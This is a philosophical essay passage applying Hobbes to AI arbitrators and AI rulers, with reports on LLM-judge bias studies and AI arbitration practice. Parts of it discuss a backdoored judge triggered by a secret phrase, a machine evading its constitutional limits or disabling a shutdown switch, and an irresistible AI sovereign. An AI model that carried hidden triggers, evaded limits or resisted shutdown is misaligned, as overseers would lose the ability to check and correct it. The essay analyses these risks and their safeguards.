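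Patience seems easier for an AI system to achieve. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider of private arbitration, promotes AI tools that analyse thousands of documents. It also mentions lawyers whom courts disciplined for citing cases that such tools had invented, so a tool that can read without tiring may still lack the accurate memory that Hobbes asks for.

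Equity is the hardest of the four. Hobbes says that a judge comes to understand it through her own reason and reflection, not by reading other people's books. He also says that past rulings do not bind her. His example is a rule recorded by the English lawyer Edward Coke, under which an innocent man who fled a felony accusation lost his goods even after a court acquitted him. Hobbes calls this condemning the innocent, and says that no number of earlier rulings could make it equitable.

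A system that learned from those judges' rulings would probably go on taking the man's goods. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the AAA trained its AI Arbitrator on more than 1,500 past construction awards. Omer Er, a New York lawyer interviewed in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), warns that such a collection contains past human biases, and that a system trained on it may suppress new legal arguments. Human arbitrators also learn from old awards, but one of them can decide that the rest were wrong and rule differently.

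Hobbes also says that a judge should learn the facts from the witnesses, and that if she saw the crime herself, she should ask the sovereign to appoint another judge and then testify. A language model's training data may contain thousands of newspaper articles about a quarrel between two states. These articles are in effect testimony taken in before the hearing begins, and more of them may be in one side's language than in the other's.

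### Biases that researchers have measured

Most research on language models as judges is about grading other language models' answers, a more modest task than arbitration. The closest thing to a trial is a *pairwise comparison*, in which the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that several studies have found that reversing the order of the answers can change the choice.

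The villages could use a simple check to find out whether the system rules for whichever village it reads about first. They could submit the dispute twice, reversing the order the second time, and count contradictory rulings as a tie. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) did this for each comparison in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. A tie would still leave the villages without a ruling, and they might have to draw lots.

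Pombal and his co-authors were mainly studying *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. They had twelve models mark answers against yes-or-no criteria. In two of their three tests, a computer program could check the verdict, for example by running code. They measured how often each judge passed failing answers, then divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On a coding test with 5,685 checks, most judges had a ratio significantly above 1, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a ratio of about 20.

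GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on that test, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct, so a judge can be right nearly all the time and still be far more lenient towards its own failures than towards those of others. The result does not hold for every judge or every task. When GPT-5 checked whether answers had followed simple instructions, such as using no commas, its ratio was about 1.5, with a margin of error wide enough to include no bias. On a medical test, Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on its own answers than on other models'. But self-preference was much more severe when judges compared two answers than when they marked answers one at a time, which is a problem for arbitration because disputes usually have two sides.

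Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues suspected that much of this apparent favouritism is confusion (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026). A model that gets a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer by chance. They repeated four earlier studies with 16 models and nine datasets, then replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, favouritism could not explain its choice.

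With this control, about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. On a test of general helpfulness, one small model preferred its own inferior answers 37.6 per cent of the time, only 4.9 percentage points more often than it preferred the replacements. For another model, the difference was still 22.9 points. Most of these models are older and smaller than those Pombal and colleagues tested. The two studies suggest that self-preference is real in some judges and that early reports exaggerated it. The villages would have to test the particular system they meant to use.

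Self-preference could matter in a dispute even though the AI system is not a party to it. Suppose the upstream headman writes his case with the same model that will judge it, and the downstream priest writes his by hand. If the model favours text like its own, the headman has an advantage that both men may be unaware of. Removing the names from the documents would not help, because the style would remain.

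Some biases are more directly political. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked models to describe politically prominent people, and found that the moral assessments in the answers differed between models from different parts of the world, and even within a single model depending on the language of the question. Two states that brought a border dispute to such a system might well disagree about which language to use, although describing a politician is a different task from ruling on a border.

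People can also exploit these weaknesses. The law firm Dechert already advises parties before the AAA's system to organise their submissions for "AI readability", with clear headings and concise statements (*Arbitration*, 2026). That is harmless, and advocates have always tried to please the judge. But a trick that works on one copy of an AI system will probably work on every copy, whereas human judges differ in what pleases them.

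### When one side built the system

If the upstream village built the AI system, it stands to gain from the system's ruling, though the system itself may gain nothing. Under Hobbes's rule against judges with a visible stake, the downstream people would then have no obligation to trust the system, even if it were perfectly fair.

They might still be wise to accept it. In the earlier bargaining model, fighting was worth 0.2 to the downstream village when the whole river was worth 1. If the system can find a less wasteful way to share the water, raising the river's total value to 1.2, a fair award would give the downstream village 0.6 and a rigged one 0.3. Even if the villagers are certain that the award is rigged, they would get more by accepting it than by fighting.

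But war is rarely the only alternative. The villages could take the water on alternate days, which would give each of them 0.5 without requiring either to trust the AI system. If *g* is the chance that the upstream village rigged the system, accepting the system's judgment is worth 0.6 − 0.3*g* to the downstream village. The downstream village should therefore prefer the system to alternate days only if *g* is below 1/3.

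The villagers should be equally suspicious of anyone who can change the system later. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which further training made models better at recognising their own text and more inclined to favour it. If training can strengthen a bias by accident, a village with access to the system could presumably do so on purpose, perhaps in a single night before an important case.

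Neutrality is a serious difficulty in disputes between states, because the most capable AI systems come from companies in the United States and China, and neither government is likely to regard a system from the other's industry as neutral. They could choose a weaker system from a third country, and they might lose little by doing so, since a judge doesn't have to be the wisest available to keep the peace.

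They could also set up a panel on which each side supplies one system and both accept a third. If the first two always vote for the side that built them, the third decides every case, and the panel is only as impartial as that system. Biased systems can still be useful as advocates, because each will look for mistakes in the other's argument. A majority vote can help when the members' biases are milder. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of models from five families showed less self-preference than its members did individually, though some remained. The quality of the panel's members contributed more to the improvement than their variety.

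If the two villages build a single system together, they have to decide how to instruct it. If they instruct it to divide the water fairly, it will need some standard of fairness, and if they leave that to the training data, they may be adopting the views of people who have never seen the river. If they instruct it to divide the water by headcount, they have already settled much of their dispute in the upstream village's favor. Building the system together keeps either side from secretly rigging it, but does not by itself give them a standard that both accept. They may do better to agree on the system without agreeing on the standard, as they would with a human judge, and accept its decision for the sake of peace.

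Inspection is more promising, because the villages can test an AI system in ways that no traveller would put up with. They can give it invented disputes, then repeat them with the villages' names swapped. If the system is impartial, the winner should switch too. Suppose it favours the upstream village in 55 of every 100 evenly balanced cases. In twenty real cases, the upstream people would win about 11, and nobody would notice. In 2,000 invented cases, they would win about 1,100. The chance of an impartial system producing a result that lopsided is less than one in 100,000.

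A dishonest builder could still defeat the test. The system might behave fairly until a particular phrase appears in the upstream village's submission, and inspectors who did not know the phrase would probably never type it. The villages would also need to be sure that the system they tested is the one that decides the case. Each could keep a sealed copy and run the case again afterwards. This would reveal a last-minute change to the system, but not a response to a secret phrase that was built in from the start.

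### AI arbitration in practice

The best-known AI arbitrator drafts awards, but a human arbitrator revises and issues them. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the system for cases with two parties and no live witnesses. Mondaq's *International Arbitration* reports that the AAA developed it with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. The parties submit documents, without a hearing, and the system summarises each side's claims and evidence. After the parties correct the summaries, the system analyses the main issues and drafts the award.

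According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a human always decides the case. The parties never see the system's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so the losing party can't tell how much of the decision came from the person who signed it. Still, the parties treat the human arbitrator's ruling as final, not the system's, so they do not have an AI arbiter in the sense used here.

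The AAA says the system saves 35 to 45 per cent of the cost of an ordinary case and 20 to 25 per cent of the time. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) traces these figures to early testing. The time figure also conflicts with another AAA claim, quoted by Bloomberg Government, that cases can take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would save at least 40 per cent of the time.

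By March 2026, four months after the launch, the system had not produced any awards. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) attributes this partly to the requirement that both parties consent, either in advance or after a dispute arises. Once there is a dispute, one side often gains from delay or thinks a human judge would suit it better. If firms hesitate to use a supervised system for small building claims, even though courts can enforce its awards, states will presumably be much more hesitant to use one for questions of war.

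Hobbes's argument suggests that rivals should choose their judge early, before they know what they will quarrel about. This matters even more for an AI system, because a party can sometimes test its case on similar AI reasoning beforehand. The AAA's Resolution Simulator gives one party a non-binding prediction using the same AI reasoning as the AAA's AI Arbitrator, and Dechert recommends it for rehearsing a case. If each village had a copy of its future judge, it could try out a hundred versions of its argument and find out whether it was going to lose.

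In the earlier model, any award that gave the upstream village between 0.4 and 0.8 of the river would hold without force. Suppose one AI system would award it 0.5 and another would award it 0.7. Either award would keep the peace, but if the villages can run both systems before choosing one, they will disagree about which to use, because each village will want the system that gives it more water. If they had chosen a system before the drought, neither would have known which one to prefer. The sealed copies that make an AI judge easier to check should therefore stay sealed until it has ruled.

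A Canadian case shows how a losing party may react when an arbitrator uses AI without being asked to. An arbitrator in Quebec dismissed a C$1.225 million claim because the claimants had missed a deadline. His award cited four court decisions that did not exist, an article that nobody could trace and a real decision that was irrelevant. The claimants went to court, and in April 2026 a judge annulled the award. According to Mondaq's *When AI Hallucinates The Law*, the court held that the arbitrator had delegated part of his decision to AI and had damaged the parties' confidence in the award.

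The court's reasons are surprisingly Hobbesian. The judge held that a mere error of law would not have justified interfering, as Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026) reports. The parties had chosen a particular arbitrator for his expertise and were entitled to have *him* use it. They had to put up with a wrong ruling from their own judge, but not with a ruling from a judge they hadn't chosen. (A comment under the article, posted in the arbitrator's name, says that he wrote the whole award himself and that his reasoning was complete before anyone added the references.)

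Parties may still be able to choose a machine as their arbitrator. Arbitration bodies agree that arbitrators must not delegate their decisions to AI, but Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* bases this rule on the parties' own agreement. Under the New York Convention, the main treaty on foreign arbitral awards, a court may refuse to enforce an award if the procedure was not the one the parties had agreed on. Two firms that had knowingly agreed to an AI judge could not easily object on this ground. Amy Schmitz, a law professor interviewed by Bloomberg Government, still doubts that American courts would enforce a purely automated award. A refusal would matter a great deal to the firms but very little to the villages, which have no court to ask for enforcement.

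### Being impartial and being believed

Even if an AI system is perfectly impartial and both villages privately trust it, each village may still doubt that the other will hold back. If the upstream people think there is a one-in-five chance that their neighbours distrust the system and will raid them after an unwelcome ruling, they may attack first, as in the earlier first-strike game, even though their neighbours planned no raid.

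So each village needs to know that the other trusts the system. Public tests can help. If both headmen watch together as swapping the villages' names in a case also swaps the rulings, each learns something about the system and sees that the other has learned it too. A technical report on the system's error rates might contain better evidence, but it would do less to keep the peace if only the engineers could understand it.

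Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, distinguish whether an authority follows its rules from whether people recognize its right to govern. They say recognition plays a minimal role in Hobbes's theory because his sovereign's authority comes from its power to enforce peace. This is roughly right about a sovereign, but an arbitrator that can't enforce its judgments depends almost entirely on recognition.

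*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, provides some evidence about whether people would recognise an AI judge. Ordinary people rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge, and they thought the human proceedings fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. The AAA's system offers no hearing and does not show the parties its analysis, so it relies on the human arbitrator's signature to make up for both.

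Attitudes may have changed since then, as people have become used to AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who did not. This comparison does not establish that experience increases trust, as the title claims, because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it. The association also has a commercial interest in the finding. A lawyer who trusts AI to summarise her documents may still object to it ruling against her client.

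Neither study shows what people do after an AI system has ruled against them, which is what matters most to Hobbes's argument. People can easily call a procedure fair when they have nothing to lose by it. A better experiment would let pairs of people compete for real money, have either a person or an AI system divide it, and then give the loser a chance to destroy part of both shares. If losers destroyed more after an AI system's ruling than after an identical ruling by a person, the AI system would be worse at keeping the peace, even if it judged more impartially.

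People may also trust an AI judge too readily. It has no sister in the downstream village and no visible interest in the harvest, so it can look impartial to villagers who have never asked who trained it. If it were biased, the peace would last only until somebody found out, as with the traveller's secret bias, but here the discovery would cast doubt on the rulings of every copy of the system.

When states take a dispute to an arbitrator, most of the people who bear a loss had no part in choosing the arbitrator. A government that agreed to an AI arbitrator may have watched every test and be quite sure that the ruling against it was honest, but it still has to explain the loss of a province to soldiers and voters who saw none of the tests. An ambitious general can tell them that the enemy rigged the machine, and most of them will have no way to check.

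## An AI system with sovereign power

An AI system that could enforce its own rulings could stop the general's soldiers from marching, so it would not have to persuade them that it had judged honestly. Hobbes would call such a system a sovereign, and some of his claims about sovereigns make a machine look better suited to the role than a king.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls major matters such as taxes and territory. A world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Bostrom wants a good singleton mainly because it could end arms races and other contests that independent powers may be unable to stop, which is close to Hobbes's reason for wanting a sovereign.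 He thinks it more likely than not that some singleton will eventually form.

In the earlier example of two states with vulnerable missiles, each state did better by holding back only if it was about 98 per cent sure that the other would too. Suppose both states build an AI system to enforce a treaty, and it can reliably stop any first strike. Holding back is then safe however little a state trusts its rival, and attacking gains it nothing, though both governments still have to trust the AI system.

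Bostrom adds that such a machine might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life, rather than meddling like a large bureaucracy. In the river valley, the sluices would open on the right day and raids would fail.

Hobbes's comparison of governments in chapter 19 of *Leviathan* also seems to favour an AI sovereign. He prefers a monarch to an assembly because a monarch can take secret advice from anyone and cannot disagree with himself out of envy. But a monarch may ruin a subject to enrich a favourite, and the crown may pass to a child. An AI system has no relatives to enrich and would not come to power as a child. It might not need what Hobbes calls an "artificial eternity of life", the right of succession that keeps a state going when its rulers die.

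The last advantage is doubtful, because companies often replace their AI models, and somebody has to choose each successor. Hobbes argues that whoever has the right to name the next ruler is already sovereign, since nobody can give away what they do not possess. On this view, a company that chooses the next version is the sovereign. If the system chooses its own successor, the villagers still have no say in what will rule their grandchildren.

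### Actors, authors and masks

Hobbes wanted people to give their power to one man or one assembly, and in chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, he explains how either could act for a whole people. A representative is an "actor", and the people who own the actor's words and deeds are the "authors". A crowd becomes one person when a single representative acts for all its members, with the consent of each.

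Under an AI ruler, the villagers would be the authors and the machine only the actor. Hobbes's remark in the same chapter that a bridge or a hospital cannot be an author, and so cannot authorise anyone to act for it, therefore does not rule out an AI ruler. An actor needs words or actions that people can treat as their own, and an AI system can supply both. Hobbes had only human representatives in mind, but he says the unity of a people comes from the unity of its representative, and a machine that issues a single ruling might provide that unity as well as a king does.

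The case is harder when the machine goes beyond its instructions. Hobbes says that a covenant an actor makes without authority binds only the actor, "there being no author but himself". A human steward who promised away the villages' timber without permission would owe the timber himself. But if a machine, like a bridge, cannot be an author, its unauthorized promise would bind nobody.

Hobbes's sovereign cannot exceed his authority, because the people authorise everything he does. Villagers who gave a machine only limited authority would need to name a person to answer for anything it did beyond that authority. In *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan gives a similar reason for keeping people involved in automated decisions. He argues that a person has to bear the consequences of an algorithm's mistakes until somebody finds a way to punish algorithms.

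The villagers also need to know who is really acting. Hobbes notes that "person" comes from the Latin word for an actor's mask. He also discusses heathen gods, who owned property and had officers to speak for them, although "an idol is nothing" and the officers' authority came from the state. An AI ruler might be a similar idol. If a company can rewrite the AI's instructions overnight, the company is the villagers' actual ruler.

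Hobbes's example of Judea under the Romans fits this case. A single governor ruled the Jews on behalf of the Roman people, and Hobbes calls this a monarchy "of one people, over another people". If the upstream village built and maintained the machine, the people downstream would be in much the same position as the Jews. They might still gain by it, since Hobbes thinks the harm foreign rulers do comes from their lack of skill. But they would be submitting to their neighbours, which they had so far refused to do.

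### What the ruler needs from its subjects

Hobbes admits in chapter 19 that when a ruler's private interest conflicts with the public interest, the ruler usually puts his own first. But he thinks monarchy is safer than it looks, even without a kind king, because the two interests largely coincide. No king can be rich or secure if his subjects are too poor or too divided to fight his enemies.

This argument depends on what a king needs, which is mostly other people's taxes and service. A machine needs electricity, cooling and spare parts. As long as the villagers supply them, a version of the argument still holds. If the machine took a third of the river to cool its computers, the harvest would fail, the people who repaired the machine would leave, and it would eventually stop working. But if other machines did the repairs, it could take the water and lose nothing.

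Its designers may have trained it to care about the harvest rather than its computers. It might then govern better than any king, since it would not put its own comfort ahead of the harvest. But the villagers would be relying on the training having worked, and Hobbes's argument gives them no assurance that it did. A machine's lack of greed and pride is not entirely reassuring either, because wanting riches and glory gives a ruler something to lose by governing badly, and the machine may have no such incentive.

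A machine could also regulate far more of its subjects' lives. In chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes says that subjects are free in whatever the sovereign has left unregulated, such as where they live, what they eat and how they bring up their children. He could take this freedom for granted because he thought no state could make enough rules to cover everything people do. A king also lacks the time and the spies to supervise every household. An AI system could come much closer to doing so. Its subjects' freedom, which under a king depends partly on the limits of what he can do, would then depend entirely on the system's restraint.

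### Power that nobody can resist

A human sovereign gets nearly all her power from other people. When the traveller's guards lost confidence in her, they went home, and she could no longer protect anyone. An AI ruler with machines for guards would not depend on anyone's confidence. If it stopped protecting its subjects, they might no longer owe it obedience, as Hobbes says, but they would have no way to act on that freedom.

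The subjects of an AI ruler might not know that their ruler had changed. According to Hobbes, if an enemy takes a king prisoner, his subjects must go on obeying the officers he appointed, but if the king submits to the enemy, they must obey the enemy. With a human king, people can usually find out which has happened. If someone stole control of an AI ruler, it could go on issuing orders in the same voice.

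Hobbes considers irresistible power in chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*. By nature, he says, everyone had a right to rule over everyone else, but nobody was strong enough to use it, so people gave up the right and set up a sovereign by consent. If any man's power had been irresistible, he could have ruled them all "according to his own discretion". Hobbes thinks that God rules in this way, and that God's right to afflict people comes from his power, not from having created them or from their sins. When Job, who is innocent, complains of his sufferings, God replies by asking where Job was when God laid the foundations of the earth.

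On this account, people need consent to rule only because they are all vulnerable, so a machine that nobody could harm would not need it. The villagers' covenant would add nothing to the machine's right to rule, and the machine would have no reason to offer them terms. Hobbes's argument began by giving each villager a reason to accept a judge, but it implies that an irresistible machine would have the right to judge them whether or not they accepted it.

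A Hobbesian could answer that the villagers have an even stronger reason to obey, since rebellion would be hopeless and the machine would keep the peace. That is true once the machine is in power. But the villagers must first decide whether to build it, and the strength it would have is a reason for caution in that decision.

Hobbes also gives conflicting accounts of what the villagers would owe such a ruler. In chapter 31 he says that irresistible power carries a right to rule, but in chapter 21 he says that nobody has an obligation that does not arise from some act of his own. A man whose conqueror spares his life and leaves him at liberty can bind himself by promising to obey, while a man kept in chains has promised nothing and may escape if he can. So people confined by a machine would owe it nothing, but those who promised to obey in return for their freedom might be bound, even if refusing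 would have been useless.

A machine that nobody could resist might still not count as a ruler. Hobbes says in chapter 31 that only someone who governs by words, rewards and threats properly reigns, and that God's power over animals and stones is a kingdom only in metaphor. If the machine controlled every gate and sluice so completely that disobedience was impossible, it would be managing the villagers as it managed the river.

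### Bad rulers who last

Hobbes thought that bad government brings its own punishment. In chapter 31, he lists rebellion as the natural punishment for princes' negligence. A ruler whom no one could resist would escape that punishment. Bostrom lists other checks on bad government that would disappear if there were no rival states. A badly governed country may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration, suffer invasion or learn from better-run neighbours. If a singleton goes bad, so does a whole civilisation, and Bostrom warns that surveillance and mind control might let the singleton last for ever.

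The earlier figures for the risk of violent death can show how much this matters. They were 3 per cent a year without a common judge, 0.5 per cent under a decent sovereign and 10 per cent under a murderous one. Suppose three human rulers in ten are murderous, and that decent rulers last 40 years but murderous ones only 10, because people turn on them. Ten rulers would then give 280 years of decent rule and 30 of murderous rule, with an average risk of about 1.4 per cent a year. Even if each change of ruler brought a year of civil war that killed one person in five, the average would rise only to 2 per cent.

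An AI ruler that nobody could remove would spare people these civil wars. But if it also had a three-in-ten chance of being murderous, the average risk would be 3.35 per cent, which is higher than with no judge at all. Human rulers are just as likely to be murderous, but they are safer because people get rid of the bad ones sooner. The AI would be safer than human rulers only if its chance of being murderous were below about 16 per cent. The villagers would have to judge that chance before giving it power, because they could not correct a mistake afterwards.

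### Nine agents and the strongest robber

Researchers have also made language models play the part of Hobbes's subjects. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) placed nine agents in a simulated farming world and used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date, to choose each agent's actions. Each agent began with ten units of land and two of food, and ate one unit of food a day. Each day it could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away, though no agent ever chose to give.

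The victim of a robbery could fight or concede. Strength mattered only a little in a fight. An agent with a strength of 0.9 beat one with a strength of 0.5 about 60 per cent of the time, and most agents were closer in strength than that. The agents were therefore roughly equal, as Hobbes's argument requires.

If the victim conceded, the robber became its permanent superior. The superior could take as much of the victim's land and food as it liked, and it was instructed to protect the victim from outsiders. If the superior later conceded to someone stronger, all its subordinates passed to the new superior. Dai and colleagues count a group as a commonwealth once every agent serves the same superior, directly or through others. All four runs with the standard settings ended this way, one on day 21.

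The table gives average shares of all actions across 85 runs, most of which changed one of the settings.

| | Before the commonwealth | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Offers that the other agent accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The fall in robbery is large, but the rules explain part of it. Subordinates had to accept whatever their superior did, so resistance was bound to become rarer. Agents were also told that robbing a subordinate would bring no fame. Trade grew, but agents were no more willing to accept a deal than they had been at war. They accepted about 30 per cent of offers under the commonwealth, compared with 33 per cent before.

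Dai and colleagues describe the result as the authorisation of an absolute sovereign, but the agents never met to choose anyone, and the winner never judged a dispute. Each agent gave in to a robber, which its instructions told it to do only after losing to that robber many times. Hobbes would recognise this submission to the strongest as sovereignty by conquest, which he thought as legitimate as sovereignty by agreement, so the simulation matches part of his theory. But it provides no evidence that parties who disagree about what is just will let somebody else decide.

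Dai and colleagues also wrote much of Hobbes's psychology into the instructions, telling the agents to distrust strangers and to want to avoid violent death, but to prefer death to slander. The agents' Hobbesian behavior is therefore not surprising, and the researchers claim only a "structurally Hobbesian" pattern. The effect of memory is more interesting because it seems less directly scripted. Agents normally remembered their last 30 actions. When the researchers cut this to a single day, the agents took far longer to submit or never did, apparently because they forgot their defeats.

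An earlier experiment, described in Long's Harvard undergraduate thesis *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), came closer to an agreement. It used simple programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Ordinary programs of this kind often fail to cooperate when they can gain in the short run by defecting. Long's programs could take account of how the others were learning, and they could set up a sovereign by majority vote. The sovereign then changed the rewards for different actions, and the programs learned to cooperate.

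These agents did choose their ruler, but Long had built the voting procedure into the game, so they did not have to agree on how to choose. They also had no views about justice to give up. Like the later simulation, the experiment put an AI system in charge only of other AI systems, so it leaves open whether people would accept an AI ruler.

### A ruler with a written constitution

The obvious way to make an AI ruler safer is to limit its powers. The villages might write a constitution that lets the machine rule only on water and forbids it to take more than a tenth of the crop or enter a house. Something would then have to check whether the machine keeps to these limits, so Ridge's dilemma applies.

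The machine cannot be trusted to check itself. A second AI system could check the first, but two systems with similar training may make the same mistakes, and somebody would have to check the second. Hobbes says in chapter 19 that a king whose power others can limit is only their minister. In Sparta the kings led the armies, but the ephors, the officials who could restrain them, were sovereign. By the same reasoning, a company that can amend the constitution or switch the machine off would be sovereign, and the villagers would need some protection against it.

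That leaves the villagers to judge breaches. As in the traveller's case, they could agree about most breaches if the limits were clear enough, so their private judgment need not lead to war. They could also build some of the limits into the machine's surroundings, which they could not easily do with the traveller. For example, if the sluice gates physically could not stay closed for more than three days, nobody would have to interpret that limit. But this works only for abuses that the villagers foresee, and a capable machine might pay someone to wedge the gates shut.

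The villagers' judgment is also useless unless they can act on it. They might keep a switch that turns the machine off when eight of the ten households use their keys together. That would let them stop a bad ruler, but also a good one that had ruled against eight households. A machine strong enough to stop a faction from using the switch could also stop the whole village. If it couldn't stop them, the households with the keys would be the real sovereign, as with the vote on the traveller, and would have to settle among themselves when to dismiss the machine.

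Rahwan accepts an arrangement of this kind. He calls algorithms "effective sovereigns" over important parts of social and economic life, but he wants society as a whole to supervise them, as citizens supervise a government whose leaders they can replace. Society would first have to agree on how to trade one value against another and on who should bear the burdens. For example, a driverless car can protect its passengers at some extra risk to pedestrians. Rahwan and his colleagues collected more than 30 million decisions from the public about such dilemmas. Such a survey can show where people disagree, but someone must still choose a rule for combining their answers, and the presupposition charge applies to that rule.

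A constitution also does little good if the machine does not keep to its purpose. Rahwan warns that algorithms that learn from experience may come to make trade-offs their programmers did not intend. Suppose the villagers tell the machine to share the water fairly and keep complaints low. It might learn that the downstream people complain less, and give them a little less water every year without breaking any written rule.

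The agents in the farming simulation did not always follow their instructions either. They had four possible actions, but when the researchers let the model draw on nearly its whole range of possible replies, some agents chose to "party" or "inherit" instead. Dai and colleagues say that prompts cannot guarantee that agents will behave as instructed. This is weak evidence about newer systems, because GPT-3.5 was probably making simple errors. A more capable machine should make fewer such errors, but it might also be better at finding ways around a limit it understood. It might even learn to disable the villagers' switch, a danger that Rahwan says researchers are working to prevent.

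Even rare breaches would matter, because a sovereign makes many decisions. If it ruled on 20 disputes a day and exceeded its authority in one ruling in a thousand, it would do so about seven times a year. If an arbitrator ordered the sluices opened without the authority to do so, villagers could ignore the ruling and leave them shut, but a sovereign would open them anyway.
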